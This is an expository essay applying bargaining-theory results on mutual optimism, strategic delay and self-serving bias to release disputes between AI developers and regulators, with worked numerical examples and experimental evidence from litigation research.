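Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argue that optimism on both sides cannot explain a war between rational opponents. They begin with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both then agree to play, the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other. Neither wins anything in a tie, and each pays a fee of less than 1/6 whatever the result. If either declines, nobody wins or pays anything.

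A player who thinks only about their own die will play on a 4, 5 or 6. With a 4, for example, Alice beats three of Bob's six possible numbers and loses to two, so she expects to gain 1/6 before the fee. But Bob will agree to play only if he has at least a 4, so Alice cannot win with a 4 and should decline. Bob reasons the same way, which leaves only 5s and 6s. A 5 can then at best tie, so both decline with a 5 as well. Two players with 6s would tie and still pay the fee, so the players never agree to play, whatever they roll.

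A high roll stands for a good private reason to expect victory, such as an impressive test record or a confident legal opinion. The other side's willingness to fight is evidence that it has a good reason too. A developer that was sure of winning based on its own evidence should be less sure once the overseer shows it is ready to go to court.

The general theorem rests on several assumptions:

- A contest happens only if both sides stand firm. Either side can have a settlement instead by choosing it, whatever the other does.
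- The terms of the settlement may depend on the facts, including facts that only one side knows, but not on how the parties behaved or who asked for it.
- Fighting costs more than settling.
- The parties share a prior and draw every inference that their information allows.
- The contest is a public event, so that both know when they are about to fight.

Under these assumptions, no equilibrium contains a contest. Suppose that in some circumstances the parties fought over a stake of 100 at a cost of 15 each. The developer must then expect average winnings of at least its settlement share plus 15, since otherwise it would settle, and the same holds for the overseer. Because the contest is public, both know when they are in those circumstances, so they can average over the same set of possibilities with the same prior. Across that set, their average winnings add up to 100, and so do their settlement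 shares. Adding the two conditions together gives 100 ≥ 100 + 30, which is impossible.

The proof has the same structure as that of the no-trade theorem, but here the settlement may be as uncertain as the contest. The parties need not know each other's probabilities, only that both are about to fight. Fey and Ramsay give the example of two countries that know they are about to go to war and can still telephone each other on a hot line. At least one will want to call with an offer the other accepts.

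Fey and Ramsay chose their assumptions to isolate mutual optimism as a cause of war, and they do not claim that all crises satisfy them. They argue that if a war breaks out while one side wants to settle and cannot, something other than mutual optimism caused it. On this view, private information can still lead to war, but through the way the parties bargain.

### Slantchev and Tarar's reply

Slantchev and Tarar accept the proof but argue that its assumptions remove the process by which optimism causes wars. In their account, optimistic parties think the risk of a fight is small, so they make demands that sometimes lead to one, rather than simply choosing to fight.

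Their model is a screening problem, in which one side makes an offer without knowing how strong the other is. Suppose the overseer makes a single offer, and the developer either accepts it or goes to the contest. The overseer believes that the developer has strong evidence with probability 0.3 and weak evidence with probability 0.7. As before, the contest is worth 65 to the developer if its evidence is strong and 25 if it is weak.

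| Overseer's offer | Weak evidence (0.7) | Strong evidence (0.3) | Overseer's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Developer accepts, overseer keeps 75 | Contest, overseer expects 100 − 80 − 15 = 5 | 54 |
| 65 | Developer accepts, overseer keeps 35 | Developer accepts, overseer keeps 35 | 35 |

The overseer offers 25 and accepts a 30% risk of conflict, because an offer large enough to guarantee a settlement would give a developer with weak evidence 40 more than necessary. The overseer prefers the larger offer only when it puts the probability of strong evidence above 4/7, or about 0.57. In general, the threshold is d/(d + c), where d is the difference between the developer's chances of winning with strong and with weak evidence, and c is the joint cost as a share of the stake. Here d is 0.4 and c is 0.3.

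Any deal from 65 to 95 would suit both sides if they knew the evidence was strong, and any from 25 to 55 if they knew it was weak. A compromise is still possible when the overseer is uncertain. The overseer puts the developer's overall chance of winning at 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52, so it would rather concede up to 67 than fight, and a developer with strong evidence would accept 65. The two sides' estimates of that chance differ by 28 points, just short of the 30 that the litigation condition requires. Conflict can still happen because the overseer expects to do better with a lower offer than with 65. The litigation condition therefore identifies cases where no compromise is possible, but not every case where the parties will fail to reach one.

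Fey and Ramsay had anticipated models of this kind. They would reply that once the developer rejects 25, the overseer knows that the evidence is strong, so it is no longer optimistic when the contest begins. It would now rather offer 65 and keep 35 than fight for an expected 5, and only the rules of the model prevent this.

Slantchev and Tarar answer that one rejection need not remove all the optimism. In a version of their example with three levels of evidence, the contest reduces each side's payoff by 10 and is worth 65, 40 or 15 to the developer. Suppose the overseer gives these levels probabilities of 0.20, 0.33 and 0.47. Its best offer is 15. If the developer rejects that, the probability of the strongest evidence rises to about 0.38, but the overseer would still rather risk offering 40 than offer 65 if it had one more offer to make. But if it could keep making offers, it would eventually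 learn that the evidence was of the strongest kind and want to settle.

They also consider a hot line that never closes, which lets the side that likes the present arrangement prevent any fight by continuing to talk. That side never has to concede anything, and the dissatisfied side stays with terms it likes less than war. Peace holds only because the dissatisfied side can't start a fight. In one of their examples, a settlement gives one country 20 when it would expect 25 from fighting. The 2007 model still predicts peace, because the other country chooses the settlement.

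Slantchev and Tarar (2010) show in their online appendix how easily the theorem fails when behaviour affects the terms. In their example, one side gains slightly more if it stands firm and the other gives in than if it asks for a settlement itself. However small this advantage is, that side will stand firm if it is confident enough that the other will give in, and sometimes it will be wrong. But a small advantage justifies only a small risk. If standing firm gains one extra unit when it works and loses 30 when it leads to a contest, it is worthwhile only when the chance of a contest is below 1 in 31. For an advantage of ten units, the limit is 1 in 4. The theorem's conclusion is therefore a fair approximation when the advantage from standing firm is small.

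### When either side can start the contest

Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, dropped the assumption that both sides must agree to fight and let either side start a war alone. Optimism on both sides matters even less in these models. When the peaceful terms are fixed and the parties do not randomise their choices, every equilibrium carries some risk of war if there is any chance that one side privately expects more from war than from peace, whether or not the other side is optimistic.

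Wars can begin even when both sides are pessimistic. In one of their examples, each side is equally likely to be type A, B or C. Types A and B are evenly matched with each other, and either beats C with probability 0.65. Peace gives each side 0.50, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.10. A side of type A therefore expects (0.50 + 0.50 + 0.65)/3 − 0.10 = 0.45 from fighting an average opponent. This is less than it gets from peace, so it is pessimistic, as are the other types. Suppose each side expects the other to attack unless it is type C. An attack by either side starts a war, so a side's own decision matters only when its opponent is type C. Against a C, types A and B expect 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55, so they attack, and war breaks out in eight cases out of nine. The same game also has an equilibrium in which nobody ever attacks, so beliefs about strength alone do not determine whether there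 is a war.

A developer deciding whether to release a system without the overseer's consent could reason in the same way. It could infer that the overseer's case is weak, because an overseer with strong evidence of danger would already have issued an order. The overseer may in turn take the developer's hesitation as a sign of poor test results. Each may then act because the other has held back, even though it would have waited if it had relied only on its own evidence.

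Another example shows the reverse, with both sides optimistic but at peace. Each side expects to do well against an average opponent but has no advantage over opponents that hold back, the only ones against whom its decision matters.

Fey and Ramsay also criticise how their opponents define optimism. In the screening model, Slantchev and Tarar call the uninformed side optimistic when it thinks a strong opponent is unlikely enough to justify a low offer. War then follows from mutual optimism almost by definition. Fey and Ramsay define mutual optimism in bargaining as an empty bargaining range and require both sides to have private information. The screening example above has a 30% risk of conflict but no mutual optimism by this definition, since the two sides expect 65 and 33 from the contest, which together are less than the 100 at stake.

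They also prove that if the informed side is made slightly uncertain, optimism and war no longer coincide exactly in the model they criticize, since some weak opponents then fight as well. This criticism is limited, because the chance that a weak opponent fights falls to zero as the added uncertainty does. Their result for two equally uncertain sides is more telling. Each side is strong or weak with equal probability, and if the losses from war are small enough, a strong side rejects every offer that either type of opponent makes. War therefore occurs in at least half of all cases, although the bargaining range is empty only when both sides are strong, which is a quarter of cases.

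In the later *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, Fey and Ramsay (2019) conclude that there is only "a limited logical link" between beliefs on the eve of war and its outbreak. The two pairs of researchers therefore disagree less about whether private information causes conflict than about what to call the process. Whatever it is called, an observer who asks only whether both sides in a release dispute are confident will miss many of the disputes that are likely to break down.

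### What happens when the parties reason badly

Fey and Ramsay's 2007 theorem still holds if the parties sometimes ignore bad news or fail to notice what the absence of news implies. For example, an overseer might understand a report of a failed test but not realise that the absence of a report means the system passed. Fey and Ramsay show that their result on unilateral conflict also holds despite these mistakes, so if war occurs at all, it sometimes occurs without optimism on both sides.

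Other mistakes do make war by mutual optimism possible. One is to rule out the truth, as when a developer refuses to consider that its system might have a certain flaw. Another is to draw conclusions that overlap inconsistently from one situation to the next. In Fey and Ramsay's example of this, one country never puts its own chance of winning below 3/5, while its opponent puts its own chance at 4/7. These add up to about 1.17, so the two can fight if war does little enough damage. Fey and Ramsay also prove that for any game between rational players with different priors, there is an equivalent game between players who share a prior and process information badly. Different priors can therefore also produce a contest, even if nobody reasons badly.

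*A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism* (2019) describes players who make an easy mistake. They know how often their opponents are strong and how often they themselves win, but fail to connect the two. Suppose each of two players has either 100 or nothing, with equal probability, and the winner of a war takes everything. Equal players each win half the time, and a rich player beats a poor one 80% of the time. A poor player gains only by beating a rich one, so its true expectation, before any costs, is 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 10. A naive poor player instead multiplies its average chance of winning, 0.35, by the average prize of 50 and gets 17.5.

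The naive player forgets that the valuable prizes are the ones it is least likely to win. In the dice game, a player who made a similar mistake would keep playing with a 4, not realizing that Bob's agreement is evidence about his die. An overseer makes this mistake if it treats a developer's refusal to settle as mere stubbornness and never considers what evidence the developer might have. The article shows only that such players expect too much from war, and whether they fight depends on the rules of the dispute.

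### Which assumptions fit a release dispute

A developer can start a contest alone by releasing a system over an overseer's objections, and an overseer with the power to forbid the release can start one alone by issuing an order. Models of unilateral conflict therefore fit this situation better than the 2007 theorem. Either side can end the dispute by giving in, but neither can impose a partial release on the other. A developer that expects 65 from a contest will not give in, because shelving its system would get it nothing.

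A statute could bring the dispute closer to the assumptions of the 2007 paper by creating an interim arrangement, such as release to vetted partners only, that takes effect whenever either side asks for it. Asking would also have to carry no penalty. Otherwise a developer that requested the limited release would appear to admit that its evidence was weak, and both sides would have a reason not to ask.

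If the law instead requires approval before any release, the overseer can keep the system off the market indefinitely just by continuing the talks, so it has little reason to make concessions. The developer can start an open conflict only if it can take its complaint somewhere, such as a court. Such a law may therefore lead to fewer open conflicts without leading to more compromises.

The assumption that both sides see the contest coming is also doubtful. A developer that receives an order without specifics, as Anthropic said it did over Fable, cannot revise its beliefs in time to avoid the contest. It can still negotiate afterwards, because officials can lift the order. The screening model, which allows only a single final offer, therefore suits such an order less well than it suits the public release of weights, which nobody can recall.

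Screening fits the usual case, in which the developer holds the test logs and the overseer proposes conditions. It fits less well when the overseer has its own evidence, as officials did in June 2026. The developer can then also learn from the overseer's offer, and must judge whether a harsh condition reflects a serious finding or a bluff.

Fey and Ramsay's objection depends most on the assumption of a common prior, which is hard to defend for a technology without an accident record. The overseer learns something from the developer's willingness to fight if a test result prompted it, but not if the developer has always been more confident about systems of this kind and the overseer knows that. In the second case, the two can keep their estimates of 0.8 and 0.4 even when each fully knows the other's. The developer still wants 65, the overseer still offers at most 55, and they can agree only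 on a release that removes more harm than benefit.

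## Why are disputes drawn out instead of settled at once?

A dispute can drag on because one side is holding out to prove that its private evidence is strong, or because each side expects new evidence to persuade the other. The second reason can apply even when neither side has private information, since two parties who know everything about each other's beliefs can still expect different results from the next test.

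### Holding out as a signal

A developer can signal that its evidence is strong by holding out, if a developer with weak evidence would lose more from delay. Admati and Perry (1987), in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, describe bargainers who signal their strength this way. Cramton (1992), in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty*, explains that bargainers with more to gain from an agreement concede earlier because they lose more by waiting.

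In the earlier dispute over a stake of 100, the contest is worth 65 to a developer with strong evidence and 25 to one with weak evidence. Suppose that if the overseer could see the evidence, the two sides would settle in the middle of the bargaining range, which gives the developer 80 if its evidence is strong and 40 if it is weak. A developer with weak evidence would then gain 40 by passing for strong. Suppose also that it loses 5 for each month of stalemate, because outside researchers may find the flaw it is worried about, while a developer with strong evidence loses only 1.5. Eight months of holding out would cancel the weak developer's gain, so it settles for 40 at the start. The overseer can infer that a developer still holding out after eight months has strong evidence, and it concedes 80. That developer has lost 12 by waiting and ends up with 68, slightly more than the 65 it would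 have got from the contest. If it lost 2 a month instead, waiting would leave it with 64, so it would go straight to the contest.

This kind of delay is wasteful, because it reveals nothing about the system that the developer didn't already know, but it is hard to avoid. If the overseer settled with every developer immediately, it would have to give them all the same terms, since any developer would claim whatever earned better ones. Van Damme and Lang (2024) prove a general version of this in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*. When the value of each side's fallback is private and both know that agreement is better, a procedure that always ends in an efficient agreement cannot favour the side with the better fallback. Their proof covers cases where the parties divide something like money, and cases where the two fallback values are statistically independent.

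Admati and Perry find that delay remains even when the parties can make offers in quick succession. In field studies of union contracts summarised in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024), strikes were more common and lasted longer where there was more uncertainty about private information. The notes also report more compromise settlements than predicted by models in which the two sides simply try to outlast each other.

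### Optimism that lasts

In *Bargaining without a Common Prior* (2003), the economist Muhamet Yildiz asked whether optimism can delay an agreement when neither side has private information. In his model, two sides divide a sum of money that shrinks with time. On each date, chance picks one side to make an offer, and the other accepts or rejects it. Making the offer represents having the stronger bargaining position, which in a release dispute might come from a favourable court ruling or a shift in public opinion. The two sides know each other's beliefs but have different priors about who will make the offers. If each believes it has a 0.7 chance of making the offer on a given date, their joint optimism for that date is 0.7 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.4.

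Suppose two sides are dividing a sum of 100 that loses 30% of its value from each date to the next, and each side is certain that it will make every future offer. If there are only two dates, each side expects to take the whole sum on the second, when it will be worth 70. Together they want 140, so they cannot agree on the first date, though they could if there were four dates.

| Date | Each side expects from waiting | Total | Result |
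|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | The side making the offer takes everything |
| 3 | 70 | 140 | No agreement |
| 2 | 49 | 98 | Agreement, with 51 for the side making the offer |
| 1 | 36 | 71 | Agreement |

On date 2, each side is still certain that it would eventually win everything, but that outcome is too far away to be worth waiting for. The side making the offer can therefore get only 51 instead of 49, so optimism about having that advantage on date 2 is worth very little on date 1.

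Yildiz's immediate agreement theorem generalises this example. If both sides know that they will stay optimistic for long enough, and neither revises its beliefs along the way, they agree at once. Suppose the sum loses 10% of its value between dates, and the two sides' expectations for some date add up to at least 100 but are low enough for them to agree one date earlier. On that earlier date, waiting is worth at least 90 to them in total, which leaves at most 10 for the side with the upper hand. Even if both are certain of having the upper hand, their expectations for that date add up to at most 110. That is worth only 99 one date before, so they can agree then too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier date back to the start.

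The theorem is about optimism over the terms of a future agreement. Yildiz notes that parties may still wait if they are optimistic about an outside option they expect to take, such as a court victory. Ali (2006) found that constant optimism can also delay agreement when there are three or more parties, for example if a developer had to satisfy two agencies at once. The loss from delay becomes negligible, however, when the parties can make offers very often.

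### Waiting to persuade

Parties who are optimistic and still learning have a reason to wait. A developer that believes it has the stronger position will therefore expect coming events to show this, and it may hope that the overseer will then accept its terms. The overseer expects the same events to persuade the developer. In *Waiting to Persuade* (2004), Yildiz proves that such parties may delay agreement for a long time, and that they can know from the start exactly when they will settle.

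Suppose the developer's prior is equivalent to having held the upper hand in 7 of 10 past months, while the overseer's is equivalent to having seen the developer hold it in only 3 of 10. Both revise their beliefs each month according to who has the upper hand. Their joint optimism after *t* months is

(7 − 3)/(*t* + 10),

which begins at 0.40 and falls quickly at first. If each month's delay costs 1% of what they are dividing, solving Yildiz's model with these numbers gives a settlement after exactly seven months, by which time they have lost almost 7%.

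The two sides settle while they still disagree by 24 percentage points, because waiting another month would narrow the gap by only about 1.3 points, which is no longer worth the delay. Waiting until the gap was too small ever to delay an agreement would take about 32 years. *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz, 2010) corrects a mistake in the original proof and shows that settlement comes when the narrowing per period is between one and two times the relative loss from waiting. In this model, the delay can destroy about 17% of the value.

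The two sides settle sooner when their beliefs are firm. If their priors were equivalent to 70 months in 100 and 30 in 100, the initial gap would still be 40 points, but one month of evidence would narrow it by only about 0.4 points. Neither side would have much hope of persuading the other, so they would settle at once. Long waits are therefore more likely over a new kind of system, where a few months of evidence can change minds, than over one that both sides have argued about for years.

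In Yildiz's model, delay is certain. When bargainers delay to signal strength, delay can only be possible, because if every developer held out, the overseer would learn nothing from it. Sharing evidence would end a delay meant as a signal, but not the wait to persuade in Yildiz's model, where the two sides have already shared everything they know.

Yildiz's review reports that Yasutora Watanabe fitted a model of this kind to Florida medical malpractice cases from 1985 to 1999. The average time from filing to settlement was 7.4 quarters, compared with 6.6 in the model. The model reproduces the delays well, but Watanabe inferred the parties' beliefs from their behaviour, so the fit isn't direct evidence that they were waiting to persuade each other.

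### What one test is worth

The earlier test, which passes 95% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones, would leave the overseer's belief at 0.988 after a pass and 0.333 after a failure. The developer puts the chance of a pass at 0.933, so on average it expects the overseer's belief to rise from 0.90 to

0.933 × 0.988 + 0.067 × 0.333 = 0.944.

By the same calculation, the overseer expects the developer's belief to fall from 0.98 to 0.962.

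Suppose the two sides are bargaining over who pays for extra safeguards, and each percentage point by which one side moves the other's opinion is worth 1 unit in better terms. The developer expects to gain 4.4 by waiting for the test and the overseer expects to gain 1.8, a total of 6.2. If a month's wait costs each side less than 3.1, no terms available today satisfy both, so they wait, even though the test doesn't increase the money they are arguing about. If the wait costs each side 4, they settle today.

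If the system passed the first test, both sides would have much less to gain from waiting for a second independent test. The developer would expect it to raise the overseer's belief by about 0.14, and the overseer would expect it to lower the developer's by about 0.03, so they would settle unless they lost almost nothing by waiting. If the system failed the first test, the developer would expect a second to raise the overseer's belief from 0.33 to 0.60, while the overseer would expect it to lower the developer's from 0.73 to 0.45. A failure would therefore give both sides more reason to wait than they had at the start. Yildiz's model leaves out this possibility because it assumes that learning slows steadily whatever happens.

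### When evidence is worth waiting for

The same test is much more valuable if its result determines whether the system is released at all. Both sides favour releasing the system if it passes and withholding it if it fails. The developer puts the probability that the system is safe and passes at 0.931, and the probability that it is unsafe and passes at 0.002, so before subtracting the loss from waiting, it expects a payoff of 93.1 − 0.8 = 92.3. The overseer puts these probabilities at 0.855 and 0.01, so it expects 85.5 − 19 = 66.5.

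The limited release with half the benefit and a fifth of the harm is worth only 47 to the developer and 7 to the overseer. Both would rather wait a month for the test unless the developer would lose more than about 45 by waiting, or the overseer more than about 60. The developer would even postpone a full release that nobody opposed if it would lose less than 2.3 by waiting the month, because the test might save it from a loss of 400. Yildiz mentions models of such efficient delay, in which the parties wait because what they divide may grow and the danger is settling too soon.

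Waiting is a pure loss when no result could change what either side does. Suppose unsafe systems pass the test 90% of the time instead of 10%. A pass then leaves the overseer's confidence that the system is safe at 0.905, below its threshold of 0.95, and a failure leaves the developer's at 0.96, well above its threshold of 0.80. Unless more tests follow, they have waited a month without resolving the dispute.

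### Rivals

The risk of a rival's release can make waiting much less attractive to the developer. *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining* (Simsek and Yildiz, 2014) shows that a risk of talks ending with nothing for either side has the same effect as a higher discount rate. The paper is about bargaining in general, but a rival that takes the market while the developer waits would have a similar effect. If there is a 10% chance of this in the coming month, waiting for the test is worth 0.9 × 92.3 = 83 to the developer, less than the 90 it expects from an immediate full release. At any risk above about 2.5%, the developer prefers to release without the test.

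The overseer doesn't lose the developer's market, so it may not feel the same urgency. If both sides did share that loss, the risk of it would make them settle sooner. The pair who waited seven months when they lost 1% a month to delay would settle at once if they lost 11% a month.

A rival's launch could also weaken the overseer's objection, because some of the harm would then happen anyway. A developer that expects such a launch may wait for it in order to get better terms. Yildiz describes a similar case from John Thanassoulis, in which a seller and a buyer disagree about whether a second buyer exists. If one arrives, competition between the buyers gives the seller the whole gain. The seller and the first buyer put off a deal while

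*r* < *λ*(*p*ₛ − *p*ᵦ)*V*,

where *r* is the discount rate, *λ* is the rate at which a second buyer would arrive if there is one, *p*ₛ and *p*ᵦ are the seller's and buyer's probabilities that one exists, and *V* is the first buyer's share. Put the developer in the seller's place and the overseer in the buyer's. If the developer gives a probability of 0.8 to a rival being close to launch, the overseer gives 0.3, the arrival rate is 10% a month and the overseer's share is half, the right side is 2.5% a month. They wait if delay costs 1%. Each month without a launch makes both less sure that a rival is coming, and eventually they settle.

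### Deadlines

A steady risk that talks will end encourages an early settlement, but a known deadline can delay one. In an example from Simsek and Yildiz, two sides must agree by a fixed date or get nothing. On that date, almost any terms are better than none, so the side with more bargaining power can demand a lot. If each side expects to receive 75 out of 100 at the deadline, they will wait for it as long as money then is worth more than two-thirds as much as money today. If each expects to take everything, waiting can destroy up to half the value.

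Yildiz points out in a review that both sides might instead prefer to agree now that whoever has the upper hand next month will take the whole sum. Both would expect to gain from this agreement if each is as confident about next month as about the deadline a year away.

Real deadlines are often uncertain. Yildiz (2004) found in *Optimism, Deadline Effect, and Stochastic Deadlines* that the delay disappears if the deadline is random and the parties can make offers very frequently. Simsek and Yildiz reply that this result assumes the stronger bargaining position can pass from one side to the other at any moment. If one side tends to keep that position, an uncertain deadline also causes delay, though less than a firm one does.

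An election or a pending law can have the same effect, because it may decide who has more bargaining power for years. Simsek and Yildiz cite the political scientist David Mayhew's count of US laws passed between 1947 and 1990. Congress passed 25% fewer important laws in the two years before a presidential election than in the two years after. If a developer and an overseer both expected the unpublished US framework for powerful models to favour them, they would both have a reason to wait for it.

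### When the developer supplies the evidence

A developer that runs the tests can also decide when to end them. *Strategic Research Funding* (Escudé and Sinander, 2019) models a planner that funds research and a public that decides, at each moment, whether to act on the findings. Everyone sees every result, so the planner can't hide bad news, but it can stop funding research. If the two have the same preferences but different priors, a patient enough planner provides full information, while an impatient one may stop as soon as the public starts to act.

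Suppose the overseer allows sales whenever it is at least 95% confident that the system is safe, and a series of good results has just brought it to that threshold. The same results have made the developer 99% confident. If the developer keeps testing, a slightly bad result would halt sales that it still considers well worth making, while the benefit of finding out that the system is unsafe may come much later. A patient developer would accept the risk of a halt, but one that needs the revenue now might stop testing.

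The developer and the overseer in this example also have different stakes, but the result still applies as long as the overseer only chooses between allowing and forbidding sales. An overseer with the developer's payoffs and a prior of about 0.65 would allow sales after the same test results. The developer's potential loss matters more, because a developer that lost nothing from an unsafe release would have no reason to continue testing after approval, however patient it was.

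Escudé and Sinander's overseer can change its mind at any time, which it couldn't do after allowing a model's weights to be published. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* examines a decision-maker who chooses when to act and an agent who gathers and discloses evidence to influence the timing. The agent may want the decision earlier or later than the decision-maker does. Escudé and Sinander note that when the decision is irrevocable, the party supplying the evidence does better if it can commit in advance to what it will provide.

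## Are developers too optimistic, or overseers too pessimistic?

Other fields offer evidence of error on both sides, but a gap between two estimates does not show that either party is biased. A party is biased if its beliefs err predictably in one direction, given its evidence. The developer, who estimates 0.98, and the overseer, who estimates 0.90, may both have reasoned well, or one of them may have favoured the answer that suits it.

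### How to tell a biased belief from a different one

The most direct check is to compare both sides' estimates with a track record. Suppose the developer gives every system of a certain kind a 0.98 probability of being harmless, and the overseer gives 0.90. Each harmless release then favours the developer's estimate by only 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09 to 1, while each harmful release favours the overseer's by 0.10/0.02, or 5 to 1. It would take 36 harmless releases in a row to favour the developer by 20 to 1, and a single harmful release would cancel the evidence from about 19 harmless ones. A developer whose models change substantially from one release to the next will rarely have 36 comparable releases.

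A faster check is to see how a party revises its beliefs. A rational party expects its belief to stay the same on average, because it has already allowed for whatever it can foresee. If a developer regularly announces a 0.98 probability that its system is safe before outside tests and 0.93 after them, anyone, including the developer, could have predicted the fall.

Experimenters can also assign people to sides at random. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, explains why this reveals bias even when nobody knows the right answer. The plaintiff has only one true probability of winning, so if people assigned to opposite sides make systematically different predictions, some of them must be wrong. The method doesn't show which side is wrong. For example, both sides might underrate the plaintiff's chances, with the plaintiff's lawyers underrating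 them less.

People are not randomly assigned to work at AI companies or regulators. Those who think AI systems are safe may be more willing to build them, and those who worry about them may be more willing to work for an overseer. Spamann notes the same problem with studies of practising lawyers, who choose which side to work for.

### The accident case

In the 1990s, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer ran a series of experiments with a lawsuit adapted from a real case in Texas. A car had hit a motorcyclist, who was suing the driver for $100,000. The facts were uncertain. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) notes that no witness saw the collision itself, the driver admitted drinking earlier that day, and the motorcyclist may have been partly to blame.

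The experimenters randomly assigned one member of each pair to be the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages, and each knew the other had. Each privately guessed how much a judge had awarded, with a small bonus for a close guess, and said what settlement would be fair. The pair then had 30 minutes to agree. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) reports that the defendant started with $10 of real money and that every $10,000 in the case was worth $1. Each side lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they never agreed, the defendant had to pay the judge's award, which was $30,560.

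In the 1993 version, plaintiffs predicted an award $14,527 higher than defendants did, according to Stark and Milyavsky. The plaintiffs' idea of a fair settlement was $17,709 higher than the defendants'. Pairs with wider gaps took longer to settle and more often failed to settle at all.

That pattern did not prove that bias caused the failures, because stubborn people might both overrate their case and refuse to compromise. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) therefore varied when people learned their roles. Some knew their role before they read the file, while others learned it only after they had read the file, predicted the award and judged what was fair. Of the pairs who knew their roles from the start, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned them late. Both groups had the same file and fees, so the difference came from reading the evidence as an interested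 party.

Staff at developers and overseers always know which side they are on when they read a test result. The closest equivalent to learning their role late would be to have reviewers estimate a system's safety from test results without knowing who built it.

A later experiment shows how biased predictions can lead to deadlock when a pair doesn't settle quickly. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that predictions differed by an average of $6,562 in the 39 pairs that settled and $41,800 in the 10 that did not. By Autor's account, fees were capped at $25,000 a side, so a pair could save $50,000 by settling at once. A pair whose predictions were $41,800 apart therefore still had terms that both sides preferred to the judge's ruling. After one round without agreement, only $40,000 in fees remained to be saved, and no such terms existed.

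### What reduced the bias

The 1997 experiment tested a remedy by having half of the 98 business students write down the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating.

| | No list | List of own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Gap in predicted awards | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Among pairs who listed the weaknesses of their own cases, the plaintiff's prediction was lower than the defendant's about as often as it was higher. Neither side saw the other's list, so being candid didn't weaken anyone's bargaining position. A developer could likewise write down the best reasons to think its system is unsafe before settling on a probability, and an overseer could write down the best reasons to approve it.

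Telling people about the bias did not help. Babcock and colleagues found that participants who had been warned expected their opponent to be biased but thought themselves immune. Recognizing one's own bias may matter more. In the theoretical model of *Self-Serving Biases in Bargaining*, when one side makes a single offer, talks break down because the side making it does not understand its own bias.

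Reminding people to be impartial or paying them for accuracy did little better. Spamann had law students argue a mock Supreme Court case and then predict the result. More than half of those who had spoken for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who had spoken against it. Some had known their role for only 40 minutes. Asking them to answer as "a neutral, sober observer" made no detectable difference. Engel and Glockner's *Role Induced Bias in Court* (2014) describes earlier work in which people investigating a cheating case for one side became biased even though the researchers had told them to be fair and objective. Stark and Milyavsky report that in Engel and Glockner's own experiment, offering 100 euros for an accurate prediction did not reduce the bias.

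*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010) found that participants with a link to an interested party believed their own slanted assessments, which suggests that people are not simply exaggerating. A penalty for lying would deter a developer that knows its system is worse than it claims, but not one that believes its own claims.

Extra information can make the problem worse, because it gives each reader more facts to choose from. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found that negotiators became more biased when they had more background material, and that they remembered more of the facts that helped their side.

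### How far the experiments carry over

The original effect may be smaller than the 1995 figures suggest. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and again found fewer settlements when people knew their roles before reading. But the difference was much smaller, and the statistical comparison favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still count the replication as a success because the result went in the same direction and seemed to work through the weight people gave to each argument.

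The remedy has limits too. Stark and Milyavsky gave an updated version of the accident case to 468 students at 12 law schools. Listing weaknesses made predictions of the award less biased, but each side's view of a fair settlement stayed just as partisan. A developer and an overseer could therefore agree on what a court would do and still each consider the other's proposed compromise unfair. Researchers who tried the remedy on practising lawyers in real cases found that it failed altogether, and suggested that people with a real investment in the outcome may resist it more.

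Field evidence is harder to interpret. In *Let's Not Make a Deal*, Kiser, Asher and McShane studied 2,054 cases in which the parties rejected settlement offers and went to a hearing. Plaintiffs did worse than the offer they had refused in 61% of cases and defendants in 24%, but the defendants' average mistake cost $1.14 million and the plaintiffs' only $43,100. These rates alone do not prove bias, because when talks fail, one side will usually do worse than the offer it refused, even if both judged the odds correctly. Still, anyone who counts only how often each side was wrong will miss how much larger the defendants' losses were. Multiplying the rates by the average losses gives about $274,000 per case for defendants and $26,000 for plaintiffs.

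Professionals also choose comparisons that favor their own side. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a study that asked Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards which districts were comparable to their own. The two sides gave different lists, and strikes were more common where the lists differed more. Autor cautions that negotiators may have named convenient districts on purpose, and that something else could explain both the lists and the strikes. The same doubts apply when a developer and an overseer choose what to compare a new AI system with.

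### The Challenger estimates

Estimates within a single organisation can differ by far more than 0.98 and 0.90 do. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the break-up of the space shuttle Challenger, which killed its crew of seven in January 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers gave the lowest. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

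The 24 earlier flights had all returned safely, but this was weak evidence for the managers' figure. Even at the engineers' rate, 24 safe flights had a 79% chance of happening, so the clean record favoured the managers' figure by only about 1.3 to 1. The loss of the twenty-fifth flight favoured the engineers' figure by 1,000 to 1. If these were the only two possible figures, someone who was 99% sure of the managers' figure on the morning of the launch should have been about 9% sure of it by the evening. When the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

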